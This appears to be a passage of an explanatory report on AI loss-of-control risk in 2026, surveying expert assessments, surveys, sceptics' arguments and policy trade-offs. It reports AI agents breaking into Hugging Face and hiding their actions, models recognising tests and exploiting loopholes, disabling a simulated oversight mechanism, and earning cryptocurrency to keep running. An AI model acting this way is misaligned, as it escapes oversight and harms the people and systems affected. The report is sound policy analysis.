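On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for a broader category, "control incidents". These are significant actions that a highly capable agent takes without instruction and that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight. The category doesn't require injury, and the practices mainly concern training and evaluation, so they fit cases like the Hugging Face breach better than the incidents that users report on X. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion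 article in Eurasia Review, calls for a common format for reporting near misses that would record the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. If developers also reported how many sessions they had monitored, other people could begin to calculate rates.

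## Expert assessments and the sceptical case

Until developers publish such rates, governments have to rely partly on expert judgement about how dangerous AI is. Several large groups of experts assessed loss of control in 2026 and agreed that tests before release can miss dangers, but experts still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The International AI Safety Report (2026) came out on 3 February 2026, as part of a series that governments had asked for after a summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, led more than 30 writers. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then the panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups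 reviewed a combined draft. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the writers had full control of the content, and none of the writers listed a major AI company as an employer.

The table separates what Bengio and colleagues conclude from what they leave open.

| Subject | Conclusion | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected | Behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use |
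| Ability to escape control | Current systems lack it, but are improving in relevant areas | Which combination of abilities would be enough, and when systems might have it |
| Tendency to escape control | Models sometimes act against their developers' intentions | Whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour |

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been only theoretical until the year before publication.

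The reassuring conclusion about ability soon became outdated because it relied on evidence published before December 2025. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On longer tasks, they lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol later had a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The 11.3-hour figure requires success only half the time, so comparing it with the half-hour figure exaggerates the improvement. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July kept finding ways around obstacles for days, a persistence that earlier agents had lacked.

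### The United Nations panel and the meaning of control

The United Nations set up a separate panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Bengio as a co-chair. Its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with the Hugging Face breach and concluded that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

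The panel defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is broader than the February report's, and the difference explains much of the public disagreement about the breach. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference that significant losses of control were already happening, the Hindustan Times reported. He is right under the panel's definition. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, a column in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, argued that one break-in is still far from a situation in which people can never regain control, which is also right if the February report's definition is used.

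### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all speaking for themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers included Casper and Mindermann (2026), is the result. Such a varied group tends to leave out whatever its members dispute, so the document is better evidence of what is uncontroversial than of how large the risk is.

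Casper and Mindermann describe assessing loss of control as more prediction than empirical science. Researchers can still measure parts of it, such as whether an agent can copy itself or resist shutdown, as long as they state which model, tools, task and budget they used. Success in such a test is evidence about one ability, and a complete loss of control would require several abilities working together.

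People could also lose control of AI without any agent trying to take it. They may deliberately release very autonomous agents, and some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Institutions may also gradually hand over influence to AI. Pre-release tests give little warning of either. For example, a model that always obeys shutdown orders would pass a test of shutdown resistance, but its obedience doesn't help if its owner never intends to give the order.

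The document also reports Apollo Research's finding that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Casper and Mindermann add that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave. Testers can miss a great deal. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use.

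For outside testing, they suggest an arrangement in which neither side has to trust the other. Evaluators could run tests without being able to copy the model, which would protect the developer's secrets. The developer would not know exactly which tests they ran, so it could not prepare the model for particular questions. Researchers know how to build much of the infrastructure for this, but developers have not put all of it into practice. The arrangement would not solve evaluation awareness, because a model could still recognise a test that its developer knew nothing about.

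Casper and Mindermann also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They conclude that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

### Checks before internal use

The Singapore meeting took place two months before the Hugging Face breach. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* after the breach and focused on models that companies use internally to build other models. They argue that as AI takes over this research, people could lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned model could also tamper with the development of its successor. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent this.

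Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring that outside evaluators either test models before internal deployment or work inside the companies. They also suggest that developers report how they decide to use a model more widely within the company, how they oversee it and what goes wrong. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify what companies should measure.

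Four of the 22 authors list an AI developer as an employer: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They know more than most outsiders about internal use. The checks they propose could slow their own companies, but large companies could afford the checks more easily than smaller rivals.

The case for urgency depends on how fast AI progress might become. Economists use a number, *r*, to describe whether a growing AI workforce can outpace the increasing difficulty of research. Once AI does all the research, progress gradually fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if it equals 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. AI would then advance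 as much in 18 days, the time SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, as it does in about six months today.

That calculation assumes full automation, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited. A shortage of computing power could slow research, as could training runs that take three months or more. AI might also speed up safety research, but using AI to oversee AI is still difficult. Gioino reports that, at a press briefing, Alan Chan called the AI tools investigators had used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable".

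These assessments share contributors, so they do not independently confirm one another. Bengio chaired the February report, co-chairs the United Nations panel, sat on the Singapore steering committee and co-wrote the September paper. Sören Mindermann advised the February report, helped lead the writing of the Singapore document and co-wrote the September paper. The groups had different procedures and reviewers, but a mistake these researchers share could appear in all their documents.

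### What surveys have asked

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

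The wording affected the answers. The median was only 5% for a question about AI causing the same outcome for any reason, although that question covers everything in the narrower one. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. For example, if 45% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance but only 20% of the others would have done so, the share among all the researchers contacted would be about 24%. The survey also dates from 2023, before companies widely used agents.

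Interviews give more detail but are less representative. Lermen (2026) cites a study in which Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom identified the automation of AI research as one of the most urgent risks. Neither study included a question about how well a passed evaluation predicts safety in real use, so neither provides a figure for expert confidence in evaluations.

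Some individual estimates are much higher than the survey's median. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he adds that he hopes for a better response but still considers the risk exceptionally high. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was speaking for himself. His figure depends on a particular way of building AI, whereas the survey asked about the future in general, so the two are not quite comparable.

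### The sceptical case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among the best-known sceptics. Both contributed to the February report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how it is being used. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. Whether the email does harm depends on spam filters, the recipient's caution and the bank's checks on unusual payments.

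The same reasoning applies to an agent that makes mistakes of its own. An agent that sometimes pays invoices twice can do little damage with an account that holds $200, but a great deal with unrestricted access to a company's money. A test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this point, and list the agent's access, its permissions and the importance of the connected systems as factors that determine the risk. But a developer may release one model into millions of settings that the developer cannot inspect, and in 2026 even specialists misjudged settings they had built themselves.

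A second argument relies on ordinary institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, at the speed at which people and organisations change. Businesses could then try agents on unimportant work first, and regulators and courts would have time to respond to failures. Lianhe Zaobao reports an example from Singapore, where three government agencies and Google used a controlled environment to test agents that help people apply for social assistance. They classed the service as high in both risk and benefit, and recommended safeguards before taking it further.

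This picture of slow adoption fits AI companies least well. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic told outsiders that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not protect anyone from a failure that began inside an AI company and spread over the internet.

Sceptics also point out that laboratory results can overstate danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", an instruction few customers would give. Models that behave this way in experiments typically fail in basic ways or are caught. OpenAI's comparison of coding agents also supports the sceptics, because all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in live work.

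Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) with Rabanser and other colleagues. Casper and Mindermann cite the paper as evidence of consistent gaps between the abilities agents show on benchmarks and what they do reliably in practice. An unreliable agent is less likely to carry out a long plan to escape human control, but more likely to make mistakes such as deleting the wrong database.

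### A trial with 153 novices

In one example from biology, a high test score did not lead to practical success. By 2025, AI models had outperformed experts with doctorates at helping with virology laboratory protocols, according to Casper and Mindermann. A randomised trial published in February 2026 then tested whether AI helped 153 novices do the practical work. Of those who had AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

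Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and the upper end would almost double the completion rate. If AI had truly doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would require roughly 630 participants. The result is good evidence that these models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

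The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more useful. It also concerned misuse, where a person has to carry out what the AI explains. A novice may understand every step and still contaminate a sample. An agent that breaks into a server does the work itself and needs no laboratory skill, so we can infer little from the finding about loss of control over digital systems.

### Disagreements about the facts

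Both camps accept that evaluations can misjudge risk and that better security would have prevented some of the 2026 incidents. They still disagree about misconfiguration, partly because each side can cite the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents chose to attack but were running without the usual safeguards. The table lists three factual questions on which the camps differ and what could help answer them.

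| Question | More worried view | More sceptical view | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does misconduct in tests carry over to real use? | Training can produce tendencies that persist across settings | Unusual instructions and missing safeguards explain much of it | The same agents on the same work, with safeguards on and off |
| Will monitoring catch dangerous agents? | Recent models have become harder to oversee | Monitoring will detect and stop them | The share of planted misconduct that monitors catch in each new model |
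| Can institutions keep up? | Automated research could compress years of progress into months | Adoption depends on slower human organisations | Companies' figures on automation, computing power and the pace of research |

Most of this evidence would have to come from developers. Outsiders could run the first comparison on models with public weights, but not on models that companies use only internally.

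### How much evidence to require before acting

People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about what to do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster without the safeguard, the expected benefit in billions of dollars is

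0.5 × *p* × 1,000

The safeguard is worth its cost if *p* is above 0.2%. Someone who believes the risk is 10% would expect a benefit of $50 billion, while someone who believes it is 0.1% would expect only $500 million and decline to pay. The first person needs good reason to think that the probability is above 0.2% and that the safeguard works, but does not need proof that a disaster is likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no record of similar events to check their estimates against. A figure of 10% may be no better founded than 0.1%, even though the choice between them decides the policy. They prefer measures that would help under many assumptions, such as stronger defences and better information about incidents. Such measures have considerable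 support elsewhere. The Singapore group made society's ability to withstand failures one of its four main research areas in 2026, and Chan and colleagues put better information first among their recommendations.

The sides are further apart on slowing development. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to. The Lianhe Zaobao column cites a precedent from 1974, when scientists called for a voluntary pause in some genetic experiments because they might create dangerous organisms. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California discussed safeguards suited to different levels of risk, and experimental guidelines followed. The scientists acted before an accident had shown the danger was real. A pause in AI development could be much more expensive, and it would achieve less if competitors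 carried on.

How long a government can reasonably wait also depends on whether it expects smaller, visible failures to give it warning of a serious one.
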